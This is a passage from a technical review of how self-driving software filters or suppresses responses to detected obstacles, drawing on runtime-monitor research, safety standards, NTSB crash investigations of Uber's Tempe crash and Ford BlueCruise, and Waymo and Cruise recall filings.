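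Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts a lidar's range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth. For the 100-metre lidar in the simulations, their formula would give a safe speed of about 12 metres per second (44 km/h) in haze and 3.6 metres per second (13 km/h) in dense fog. The lidar in the Waymo data also has a blind zone close to the car, because its lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 metres away. The researchers suggest covering this zone with additional sensors mounted lower down.

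The monitor brakes only for obstacles missing from the main system's list. If the main system has detected an obstacle but the planner disregards it, the monitor does not intervene. Bansal and colleagues chose this deliberately, because swerving or stopping might cause a worse crash and the monitor cannot determine whether it would. In their example, a deer jumps into the road, and once the main system has detected it, the monitor releases the brakes even if the car then hits the deer. The design would therefore help when a false-alarm filter deletes an object from the list, but not when the object stays on the list and other software delays or blocks the response.

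False alarms are harder to tolerate in a monitor than in an ordinary detector because each one can trigger the brakes. *Safe Perception* (Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues, 2022) describes a lidar monitor, built at Intel, that is designed to reduce false alarms without hiding real obstacles. It scores every lidar point in three ways. A geometric rule measures steepness and height above the road, a neural network estimates whether something occupies that spot, and a second network classifies the matching part of the camera image. The networks help decide doubtful cases but cannot delete a point that the geometric rule clearly identifies as an obstacle. Buerkle and colleagues call this "overlook prevention" and report a miss rate below 0.2 per cent and a false-alarm rate below 2 per cent.

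This is a sensible way to combine the two kinds of software, because a network's error can remove only a doubtful obstacle, such as a low or partly hidden object, and not a clearly visible one. The monitor is also designed to find only the closest object in each lane. That is enough if the car can stop behind that object. But if the vehicle ahead suddenly changes lane to avoid a stationary car, the monitor may have too little time to respond to the stationary car, which it was not required to detect earlier.

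### Letting the monitor use learned information

The monitor in *Perception Simplex* treats nearby obstacles as dangerous even when they are in another lane, because it has no information about lanes. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives the monitor the lane boundaries that the main system's neural network has detected. The monitor still brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, but it only releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything farther to the side. It can also alert the planner to an obstacle, so the planner has a chance to find a safe path before the brakes come on.

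Designers have traditionally kept such networks out of safety monitors, and Bansal and colleagues say that certification standards prohibit a safety component from using output that nobody can verify. They prove that the original guarantee still holds if the lane detector is correct and neither it nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. The monitor must not use anything the obstacle detector depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both.

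Each design was tested ten times in simulation with an obstacle in front of the car that the learned main system had missed. The car collided every time when the learned system ran alone and stopped every time when either monitor was added. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, none of the designs collided, but their results differed in another way.

| Design | Runs completed with the obstacle in a neighbouring lane | Average time when completed |
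|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| *Perception Simplex* | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| *Synergistic Simplex* | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The older monitor stopped the car in nine out of ten runs for an obstacle that was not in the car's way. In a separate simulator, with an obstacle in the car's lane, passing the obstacle's location to the planner let the car complete 29 of 39 runs. These tests took place in clear daylight with stationary obstacles, and the ones in the table had no other traffic. Ten runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 26 per cent.

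The improvement comes from adding a learned relevance filter to the monitor. If the lane detector misplaces a boundary on a bend, a stationary car in the ego vehicle's lane may appear to be in the next one, and the monitor will release the throttle when it should brake. When both lane and obstacle detection fail, the paper gives the probability of an unsafe action as

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃

where f₁ is the chance that the lane fault misleads the planner directly, f₂ is the chance that the obstacle fault does so, and f₃ is the chance that the lane fault misleads the monitor. For the older monitor, the probability is just f₁. If f₁ is 0.2, f₂ is 0.9 and f₃ is 0.5, the figure rises from 20 to 56 per cent, compared with 92 per cent without a monitor.

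Bansal and colleagues regard the extra risk as marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety when the lane detector fails. The size of that risk depends on how often both detectors fail together. In their tests, one neural network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a scene that causes an error in one may well cause an error in the other. They did not test the monitor with incorrect lanes.

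### What the safety standards require

Two standards deal directly with hazards of this kind. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards in road vehicles that arise when no component has broken, which can result from a gap in the specification or a limit on performance. A deliberate rule to ignore stationary objects when the vehicle is above a certain speed, like Ford's cut-off in the next section, is part of the specification, while a detector's failure to recognise an overturned truck is a performance limit. Developers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, test known hazardous scenarios and show that the remaining risk, including the risk from unknown scenarios, is acceptably low.

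UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products (third edition, 2023), requires a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. The argument must address missed detections, false detections and objects that fit none of the system's categories. Developers must also choose indicators that show whether the argument still holds once the vehicles are in use.

Neither of these editions sets a maximum number or rate of missed objects. Under ISO 21448, developers choose and justify their own acceptance criteria and testing targets. UL 4600 is for assessing the quality of the safety argument and sets no minimum performance level. A developer who uses a relevance filter could use a worst-case zone to define which objects count, measure the miss rate inside it and explain why that rate is low enough. The explanation would have to fit how the vehicle is used, because the tolerable miss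 rate depends on how often a faster response prevents harm, as in the theory section's braking example.

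## Crash investigations: objects detected but disregarded

The monitor in *Perception Simplex*, which does not need to classify objects, brakes only for obstacles that the main system has missed, so it would not have helped in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car there killed a woman whom its sensors had detected 5.6 seconds earlier. The software tracked her throughout but kept predicting that she would not enter the car's path. Once it detected the danger, a rule meant to prevent false alarms delayed braking for a second. Ford also designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at motorway speeds because of concern about false alarms. In 2024, three people died when two Fords using that system hit stopped cars at over 70 mph, although the recordings leave some doubt about how much the rule contributed.

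### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents without assigning blame. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a crash involving a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with its own driving system. Shortly before 10 p.m., the car was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a lit road, with an operator at the wheel to supervise. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road from the left, at a point without a crossing. The car had a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and the system reported no faults.

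The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (the tracking history) and a goal typical of its class, such as following the lane. If that path crossed the car's own, the software changed its plan.

The table shows how the software classified the pedestrian. The last column gives the constant deceleration that would have stopped the car just short of her, calculated from the speeds and distances in the investigation.

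| Time before impact | Class | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary | 2.0 m/s² |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the left lane and stationary | 2.8 to 3.9 m/s² |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary | 4.1 m/s² |
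| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left | 4.2 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | 6.8 m/s² |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane | 8.4 m/s² |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, which could work only if she stood still, but she kept walking to the right. By 1.2 seconds the manoeuvre was no longer possible, and the software detected an emergency and began its one-second suppression of braking. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. The operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

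When the radar first detected the pedestrian, the car could have stopped with gentle braking. Uber allowed its software to brake at up to 7 m/s², which was enough to stop the car in time until about 1.5 seconds before impact. By the time the suppression began, the car had therefore missed most of its chances to stop.

### How each change of class discarded her movement

Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's tracking history. That left it with a single position, which gives no speed or direction. Judging by the width of the road, the pedestrian walked roughly 9 metres towards and into the car's lane in those 5.6 seconds. Two positions a second apart would have shown where she was heading, but the software kept changing her class and starting again from one position.

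The goals attached to the classes also caused errors. At 3.9 seconds the software had classified her as a vehicle for long enough to use some tracking history, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a vehicle there normally would. It repeated the error at 2.5 seconds, when it classified her as a bicycle. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary and considered them obstacles only if they were already directly in the car's path.

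In the theory section's terms, the reset merged a person standing in the next lane with a person walking out of it, though the two situations need different actions. The software kept the pedestrian on its list throughout, so it would have passed a test that counted how many important agents it kept. A test of relevance filtering therefore has to check both whether an agent reaches the planner and which facts about the agent do.

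Even correctly classifying the person as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned an explicit goal only to pedestrians near a crossing. Elsewhere, it could predict from a pedestrian's measured speed that they would cross, but only while it continuously detected them and classified them as a pedestrian. The NTSB concluded that the design did not account for people who cross the road away from crossings.

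Operators told investigators that they routinely met such people, and Uber trained operators to watch for them. Its fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. The design therefore failed to cover a known and common situation, rather than a rare one that a sample of past drives might lack. Operators could take over whenever the software failed to react, which may be why the gap had not led to a death before.

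### The one-second suppression of braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it feared that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres.

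After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. The software never braked hard merely to make a collision less severe, so it braked less hard for the people in the greatest danger. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

When the suppression began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian and moving at 43 mph. At a build-up of 5 m/s³, braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², longer than the time left. If the car had started braking at once within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at roughly 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With a build-up of 20 m/s³, the limit Uber adopted later, the speed would have been about 22 mph. These rough estimates hold only if she was still in the way when the car arrived, and a slightly later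 arrival might have let her walk clear. The four seconds of wrong predictions therefore mattered most, followed by the limit on how fast braking could build up and then the one-second wait.

The Volvo also had a factory-installed emergency-braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walk. The system would have braked 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact. The car would have avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to get past, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

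This is some evidence for keeping an independent monitor switched on, but the simulation came from the manufacturer and assumed perfect sensors. The car's speed was also right at the 43 mph limit of the system's pedestrian function.

### The operator's role and Uber's changes

The NTSB said the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. Her account was streaming a television programme. She spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and she looked down from 6 seconds until about 1 second before impact. Police later found that a driver could see a person in similar clothes from 637 feet away. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

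The investigators cited several contributing causes, including Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its lack of safeguards against operators becoming complacent about automation. They also cited the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Uber's design for avoiding false alarms relied on the operator, because suppressing braking was safe only if a person was ready to brake instead. But the software didn't alert the operator when the suppression started. In late 2017 Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, and it rarely checked the videos that showed what operators were doing. The human backup was weakest when the system appeared to work well, because a driver who goes thousands of kilometres without having to act is likely to stop watching.

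After the crash, Uber changed the software in four ways:

- It kept an object's tracking history when the class changed.
- It accepted that pedestrians might cross anywhere.
- It shortened the suppression step by step and then removed it.
- It allowed hard braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on and restored the second operator. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software classified the pedestrian correctly at 88 metres, started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

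Uber reported no increase in false alarms after it removed the suppression, which suggests that the suppression had prevented little harm. But by then the cars drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result does not show how many false alarms would have occurred on the old test routes without the suppression. Stopping from 25 mph takes less than a third of the braking distance needed from 45 mph, so the software can wait until an object is much closer and easier to identify.

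### Two BlueCruise crashes in 2024

BlueCruise is Ford's hands-free system for motorways. It steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the system fails to respond. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes involving 2022 Mustang Mach-E cars.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a Honda that had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, killing the Honda's driver. The road was straight and lit, and an attentive driver could have seen the Honda about 12 seconds before the crash. The Ford's driver was following directions to a charging station on the central screen, and he looked at the road for a total of one second in the last five seconds before impact.

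At night on 3 March 2024, a Ford Mach-E travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks in Philadelphia with a 45 mph limit hit a Hyundai that had stopped behind a disabled Toyota. The drivers of the Hyundai and the Toyota died. The Ford's driver had been drinking and was probably using a phone. She held it near the top of the steering wheel, where the car's monitoring camera could not distinguish looking at the phone from looking at the road.

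Neither Ford braked or swerved. Each had two separate functions that might have slowed it, and Ford's speed cut-off applies to only one of them, cruise control.

| | Adaptive cruise control | Automatic emergency braking |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Keeps a set speed and a gap to the vehicle ahead | Brakes when the driver does not respond adequately to a hazard |
| Stationary vehicles at motorway speed | Ignores them above the cut-off | May respond, but only at the highest confidence level |
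| San Antonio | Did not brake | Switched on, did not request braking |
| Philadelphia | Did not brake | Switched on, did not request braking |

### Ford's cut-off for stationary objects

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), explains in *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) that Ford designed the cruise control not to respond to reported stationary objects when the car is travelling at 62 mph or more. The NTSB puts the cut-off at 65 mph. Both cars were travelling well above both speeds.

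Ford told investigators that the software may mistake signs, bridges and other structures for stopped vehicles, and that sudden braking without cause affects surrounding traffic. The problem grows with speed because the software has to identify stopped vehicles from farther away. A car that brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² needs about 130 metres to stop from 62 mph and 190 metres from 75 mph. At 150 metres, a one-degree error in an object's direction shifts its apparent position by 2.6 metres, enough to make a roadside sign appear to be in the car's lane.

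The rule defines a vehicle as stationary if the sensors have never registered it as moving. A car that stops while the Ford is following it does not count as stationary, but one that stopped before the Ford came within range does. The system can therefore respond differently to two identical cars stopped in the same place. Movement helps distinguish a vehicle from a bridge, but an object that has never registered as moving may still be blocking the road.

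The cut-off is a hard filter for the cruise control's response. It depends on speed and on whether the object has moved, so the cruise control would not respond even to a stopped car that the sensors had identified with certainty. Braking for a real vehicle is also most beneficial at high speed. Ford's design is defensible only if emergency braking or the driver responds to stopped vehicles.

Emergency braking had no such cut-off, and according to the owner's manual, vehicle detection works at speeds up to the car's top speed. But the system brakes only when the combined camera and radar data reach level 5 on a confidence scale from 0 to 5. Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect current systems of this kind to reach the confidence needed to brake for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark. The manual warned of limits at night but did not mention that the cruise control ignores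 stationary vehicles at high speed.

So both functions were likely to fail in the same conditions, because the conditions that made one filter necessary also weakened the other. A designer who relied on emergency braking to back up the cruise control would have overestimated the protection. The remaining safeguard was the driver, and the hands-free system made it less certain that the driver would be paying attention.

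### What the Fords' recordings show

The Philadelphia car recorded the last two seconds before the crash. At 2.0 and 1.8 seconds before impact, the combined camera and radar data showed a moving vehicle 71 metres ahead, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. From 1.6 to 0.6 seconds, the data showed no vehicle. The stopped Hyundai first appeared with 0.4 seconds left, 15 metres away and with a confidence of zero. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the recorder could not show whether the driver received it.

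Full braking 0.4 seconds before impact would have cut the car's speed by at most about 9 mph. The immediate failure in Philadelphia was therefore late detection, and lifting the cruise-control cut-off would have made little difference by then. The data do not rule out an earlier radar reading that the software discarded, because the recorder stored data only on the vehicle selected as the one ahead. The camera registered no threat, so the NTSB thinks the late detection most likely came from the radar.

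The San Antonio car's recorder stored nothing about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power. Other data show that emergency braking was on and did not activate, but not whether the sensors had detected the Honda. Even if they had, the cruise control would have ignored the Honda at that speed. Tempe is the only one of the three crashes in which the records prove that a system detected the victim in good time and then disregarded her.

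The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. Contributing factors were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane, where its driver may have stopped because he had been drinking. In Philadelphia, the probable cause was the driver's impairment, distraction and overreliance on BlueCruise. Her speed contributed, as did Ford's failure to link the car's speed-limit function properly to BlueCruise.

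That function can hold the car to the posted limit, but drivers could leave it off or set it to allow up to 20 mph over it. In the Philadelphia roadworks, where the limit was 45 mph, the most permissive setting would have allowed 65 mph, still above the cut-off NHTSA gives. At 45 mph, the cruise control could have responded to stationary vehicles, and the NTSB found that the warning and emergency-braking systems would have been more likely to alert the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

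### The federal inquiry into BlueCruise

NHTSA opened a preliminary investigation in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis (EA25001) in January 2025. The analysis covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-E cars from model years 2021 to 2024. For comparison, the agency also asked Ford about its other vehicles with similar systems, for a total of about 2.54 million.

Across these vehicles, NHTSA identified 32 crashes and 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents. Besides the two fatal crashes, it found four in which a Ford hit a stopped or slow vehicle, or another stationary object, in its lane. Two involved Mach-Es with BlueCruise, and two involved other Fords with a hands-on system. The remaining crashes were not all failures of the same kind, so the total of 32 does not measure how often the cruise control ignored a stopped vehicle.

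In many of the non-crash reports, drivers said that the cruise control had failed to detect or respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they had to brake hard or emergency braking activated. They often described the lack of braking as unexpected. By these accounts, a rule meant to prevent needless hard braking led to hard braking that could have been gentler if the system had acted earlier. But the reports are drivers' allegations, and a rate can't be calculated from them without knowing the distance driven.

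In June 2025 the analysis was still under way. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025) asks Ford for the engineering justification of any rule that restricts braking according to speed or type of hazard, why it chose its thresholds, and which alternatives it considered. It also requests the total distance driven with BlueCruise engaged, which would allow the agency to calculate a crash rate. The letter treats the failure to avoid such crashes as an alleged defect, and the agency had not concluded that one existed.

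### The costs of needless braking

Designers have good reason to worry about false alarms when real hazards are rare. Suppose a car passes one bridge or overhead sign per kilometre and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once every 100,000 kilometres. If the software misclassifies one structure in 10,000 as a vehicle, it will raise ten false alarms for every real one, so an alarm has only about a 9 per cent chance of being real. By the rule in the theory section, braking is worthwhile only if its benefit when the vehicle is real is more than ten times the harm of braking unnecessarily.

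That harm depends largely on the traffic behind. If the car loses speed Δv and the following driver brakes in the same way after a delay t, the gap between them shrinks by

Δv × t

If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, a false alarm that brakes at 7 m/s² for one second shortens the gap between the vehicles by 10.5 metres. One that brakes for three seconds shortens it by 31.5 metres. At 30 metres per second, the one-second braking endangers only a driver following less than 0.35 seconds behind, while the three-second braking endangers anyone less than about a second behind. A system that releases the brakes as soon as it finds that a detection was false therefore does much less harm than one that keeps braking.

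A milder first response also makes false alarms less disruptive. Ford already applied this idea to its warnings, which need less certainty than emergency braking because a needless warning does not slow the car. Cruise control could similarly ease off the accelerator at a doubtful detection and brake as the evidence improves. False alarms would still be possible, but the system would not be limited to a full response or none.

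Few measurements exist of the harm caused by needless braking. Ford's explanation to the NTSB contains no figure for how often its cars would brake needlessly without the cut-off, or for how many crashes that would cause. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed unexpected braking. Drivers also run into the back of cars that brake normally, so 25 is only an upper limit on the number of these crashes that needless braking could have caused.

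Designers also argue that drivers who experience false alarms will switch a safety system off and lose its protection against real hazards. A Mach-E driver can switch off emergency braking for the rest of a trip and still use BlueCruise. Neither driver in the fatal crashes had done so, so these cases provide no evidence for the argument. The NTSB recommended that Ford require emergency braking to stay on whenever BlueCruise is in use. This would make false alarms harder for drivers to avoid, so Ford would have to keep them rare.

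Some suppression is therefore justified, but whether these particular rules are justified remains unproven. Uber's rule withheld hard braking even when a crash had become certain. Ford's rule applied above a fixed speed, however strong the evidence of an obstacle. To justify either rule, a designer would have to compare the number of crashes it prevents with the number it allows, and the published files contain neither figure.

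### The new US standard for emergency braking

When Ford built these cars, no federal standard set a minimum performance for emergency braking. The Mach-E did well in safety organisations' own tests, but those tests covered lower speeds. The US government's rating programme and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety tested emergency braking for a stopped car only up to 25 mph, and Euro NCAP, the European rating programme, tested it up to about 50 mph. A good score was therefore weak evidence of how the system would perform when approaching a stopped car at 75 mph.

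NHTSA issued a standard, FMVSS 127, in May 2024. As the NTSB described it in March 2026, it requires emergency braking on all new cars and other light vehicles, and most must comply by 1 September 2029. NHTSA turned down a request to reconsider the rule in November 2024 and made only minor technical changes. The standard has three main performance requirements:

- At speeds up to 62 mph, the car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead, including a stationary one.
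- Between 62 and 90.1 mph, emergency braking must activate, but the standard does not specify by how much it must reduce the impact speed.
- At speeds up to 45.4 mph, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian.

The requirements, which also apply in the dark, limit how much a designer can suppress, because a car that takes too long to confirm an obstacle will fail the test. If the Ford in Philadelphia had been travelling at the 45 mph limit, it would have had to avoid the stopped car completely. At the speeds of the two crashes, the standard would have required only some braking.

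Even that could save lives. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit a stopped vehicle at about 39 mph if it began full braking 146 feet away, the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph. One study of US crashes put the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76 per cent at 74 mph and below 1 per cent at 39 mph. But a system could meet the standard with much later braking, which would reduce the benefit.

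The standard covers emergency braking but not cruise control, so Ford could keep its cut-off. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has tested how cruise control responds to stationary vehicles, and its current procedure includes speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Such a test would reveal a cut-off at 62 mph. Ratings based on these tests would at least let buyers compare how manufacturers balance false alarms against missed vehicles.

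### What investigators can and cannot learn from crashes

Investigators of the Tempe crash could separate the effects of class changes, goals and suppression because Uber supplied detailed recordings from the whole trip. No benchmark in the earlier sections traces a single missed input so closely from detection to impact. The BlueCruise investigators had less data, since US rules do not require cars to record what a partial automation system detects. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. Crashes with neither a death nor a persistent investigator may never be documented.

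Investigators can show that the response suppressed in Tempe would have helped, but they have no records of the drives in which the same rule stopped a car from braking hard for a shadow or a plastic bag. Those drives would count in favour of the rule.

Uber and Ford both said they suppressed responses because of false alarms, and neither cited a shortage of computing power. Uber's suppression lasted a fixed one second and Ford's cut-off depended on the car's speed, so a faster computer would not have changed either rule.

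## Recalls and defect files: what the wider record shows

Investigators closely examined the Tempe and BlueCruise crashes, but there were only three. Recall files cover thousands of robotaxis, though they usually explain a failure in a sentence or two. The table lists eight recalls by Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi unit. Only one, over utility poles, is known to involve a score that made the software give an object less weight. In most of the others, it is unclear from the public account whether a filter removed anything.

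A manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a report with NHTSA describing the defect, the number of vehicles involved and the remedy. A robotaxi company owns its fleet, so it has often installed new software before it files. NHTSA also opens its own inquiries, using a preliminary evaluation to investigate a possible defect and a recall query to check whether an earlier recall fixed the problem.

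| Recall | Vehicles | Failure, as the company described it | Remedy | Was an input filtered out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, utility poles (2024) | 672 | Pole given a "low damage score" | Software and map updates | Downgraded; removal not stated |
| Waymo, gates and chains (2025) | 1,212 | Fault in detection or in response | Software update | Not stated |
| Waymo, freeway construction zones (July 2026) | 3,871 | Zone not recognised, or other hazards given priority | Software update and operating changes | Not stated |
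| Waymo, closed freeway lanes (November 2026) | 4,488 | Cars entered closed lanes and kept driving | No freeway driving; final remedy pending | Not stated |
| Cruise, articulated bus (2023) | 300 | Wrong prediction of the bus's movement | Software update | Not stated |
| Waymo, police hand signals (November 2026) | 4,488 | Poor response after an officer was hidden from view | Software update | Not stated |
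| Waymo, school buses (2025) | 3,067 | Car yielded, then moved off to avoid blocking a vehicle | Software update | Apparently not |
| Waymo, flooded roads (May 2026) | 3,791 | Car detected a flood and slowed but did not stop | Limits on where and when cars drive; final remedy pending | Not at detection; later steps not stated |

The vehicle count in a recall is the number of cars that ran the software, not the number that failed. Waymo, for example, recalled 3,067 cars over a school-bus fault that it had linked to 12 traffic citations.

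### The low damage score for a utility pole

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) describes a crash in Phoenix on 21 May 2024. A driverless car was pulling over at low speed in an alley when it hit a wooden utility pole. Nobody was hurt. According to Waymo, such a collision could happen only if four conditions held together:

1. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
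2. The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
3. The pole was in the car's intended path.
4. There was nothing else near the pole that the car would avoid.

The system gave the pole a low damage score, so it must have detected the pole. Waymo does not define the score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm a collision would do, which would let a car ignore a plastic bag or overhanging leaves. If so, the score is meant to prevent needless reactions, and a faster computer would not have helped. Waymo also does not explain why the pole scored low or what effect a low score had. It may have removed the pole from the planner's input, which would make the score a hard filter, or it may only have led the planner to rate hitting the pole as less bad than stopping.

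*The Waymo utility pole crash* (2024), a post on a blog about autonomous-vehicle safety, raises the question of how this score got through peer review, simulation and road testing. The four conditions may partly explain it. If each held independently in one out of ten encounters with a pole, all four would hold in one out of 10,000. In the rest, the car would miss the pole for some other reason, and a test that counted only collisions would record a success. For example, if there were a bin next to the pole, the car would steer around the bin and the error would stay hidden. Testers who checked the scores as well as the car's path could have found the fault without waiting for a crash.

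Waymo changed the software's response to poles and added the missing hard edges to its maps. The map correction protects only against poles that Waymo has mapped, so avoiding a newly installed pole would still depend on the software.

### Gates, chains and construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) attributes collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers to "the manner in which the object was detected" or to the system's response. For a collision with a chain, this wording fits two explanations. Software that removes noise might have deleted the chain, because a chain is thin and may return only a few lidar points. Alternatively, the planner might have received the chain and treated it as harmless.

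NHTSA had listed seven such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about nine more. None caused injuries. The last took place on 11 December 2024, while Waymo was still installing the corrected software across its fleet. Waymo does not say which software version that car was running, so it is unclear whether the car had the fix. The company claims only that the update "significantly reduced the likelihood" of hitting these barriers.

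The recall over construction zones is similarly ambiguous. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes thirteen incidents. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane by driving between the cones. Waymo says the Bay Area cars failed to recognise the zone "and/or" gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The first fault calls for better detection and the second for better weighing of hazards, since a car might recognise the cones and still drive between them to avoid a slow lorry.

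The new software addresses both causes, so one cannot tell from the remedy which was more common. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. If the detection is false, slowing down does less harm than braking hard.

Waymo had updated its whole fleet by 29 June, but its cars entered closed lanes again in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which led to a collision or injury. California barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States. The June update had not solved the wider problem of closed lanes, though the new incidents may have had different causes. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*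 (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that Waymo attributed them only to unusual circumstances.

NHTSA's inquiries can be just as hard to classify. In May 2026 the agency opened one into Avride, another robotaxi developer, after 16 crashes in a fleet of about 200 cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes videos in which the cars change lanes into other vehicles and strike stationary objects that partly block the lane. Each car had an operator in the driver's seat. The videos cannot show whether the software missed an object, rated it harmless or misjudged the gap.

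### A hidden bus front and a hidden police officer

On 23 March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to the company's explanation, quoted in InsideEVs' *GM Cruise recall after bus accident*, the car perceived both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out from a stop, but the rear section then blocked the car's view of the front one. When the bus slowed, the software predicted that it would keep going, because it relied on the expected behaviour of the hidden front section, and the car braked too late.

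The rear section was directly ahead, and its speed should have shown that the bus was slowing. Cruise does not say whether the software discarded that measurement or gave it too little weight. Cruise traced the fault to a software release of 12 January 2023 and updated all the affected cars within two days of the crash. The crash caused moderate damage to the car and no injuries, according to Reuters' *GM's Cruise recalls 300 self-driving vehicles to update software after bus crash* (2023).

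One of Waymo's November 2026 recalls followed a collision. Claims Journal reports that the car had obeyed a police officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily hid the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. If the car drove off because it could no longer see the officer, its software dropped an instruction that still applied, which is the opposite of the mistake made by Cruise's software, which relied for too long on a prediction about something hidden. No single change to how long software remembers hidden objects could correct both mistakes.

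### Detected hazards that did not stop the car

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains the school-bus fault in more detail than most recall reports. Waymo designed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that, some cars that were yielding to a school bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm classified themselves as blocking it, or another priority vehicle, and drove on. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November to this behaviour and knew of no collisions.

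The car was already yielding to the bus, so the bus must have passed the filter. As in Tempe, a test that only counted the agents the filter kept would have found nothing wrong. The rule about priority vehicles predated the fault and became a problem only when the predictions changed. A miss rate measured on one software release may therefore not hold for the next, even if the filter is unchanged.

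In the flooded-road recall, the software also detected the hazard. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), an empty car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and carried on. Waymo does not say how certain the software was, or whether the car kept going because the flood might have been a false alarm. The company's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely.

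### The query into the school-bus fix

Waymo finished installing its school-bus fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to examine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after the installation was finished.

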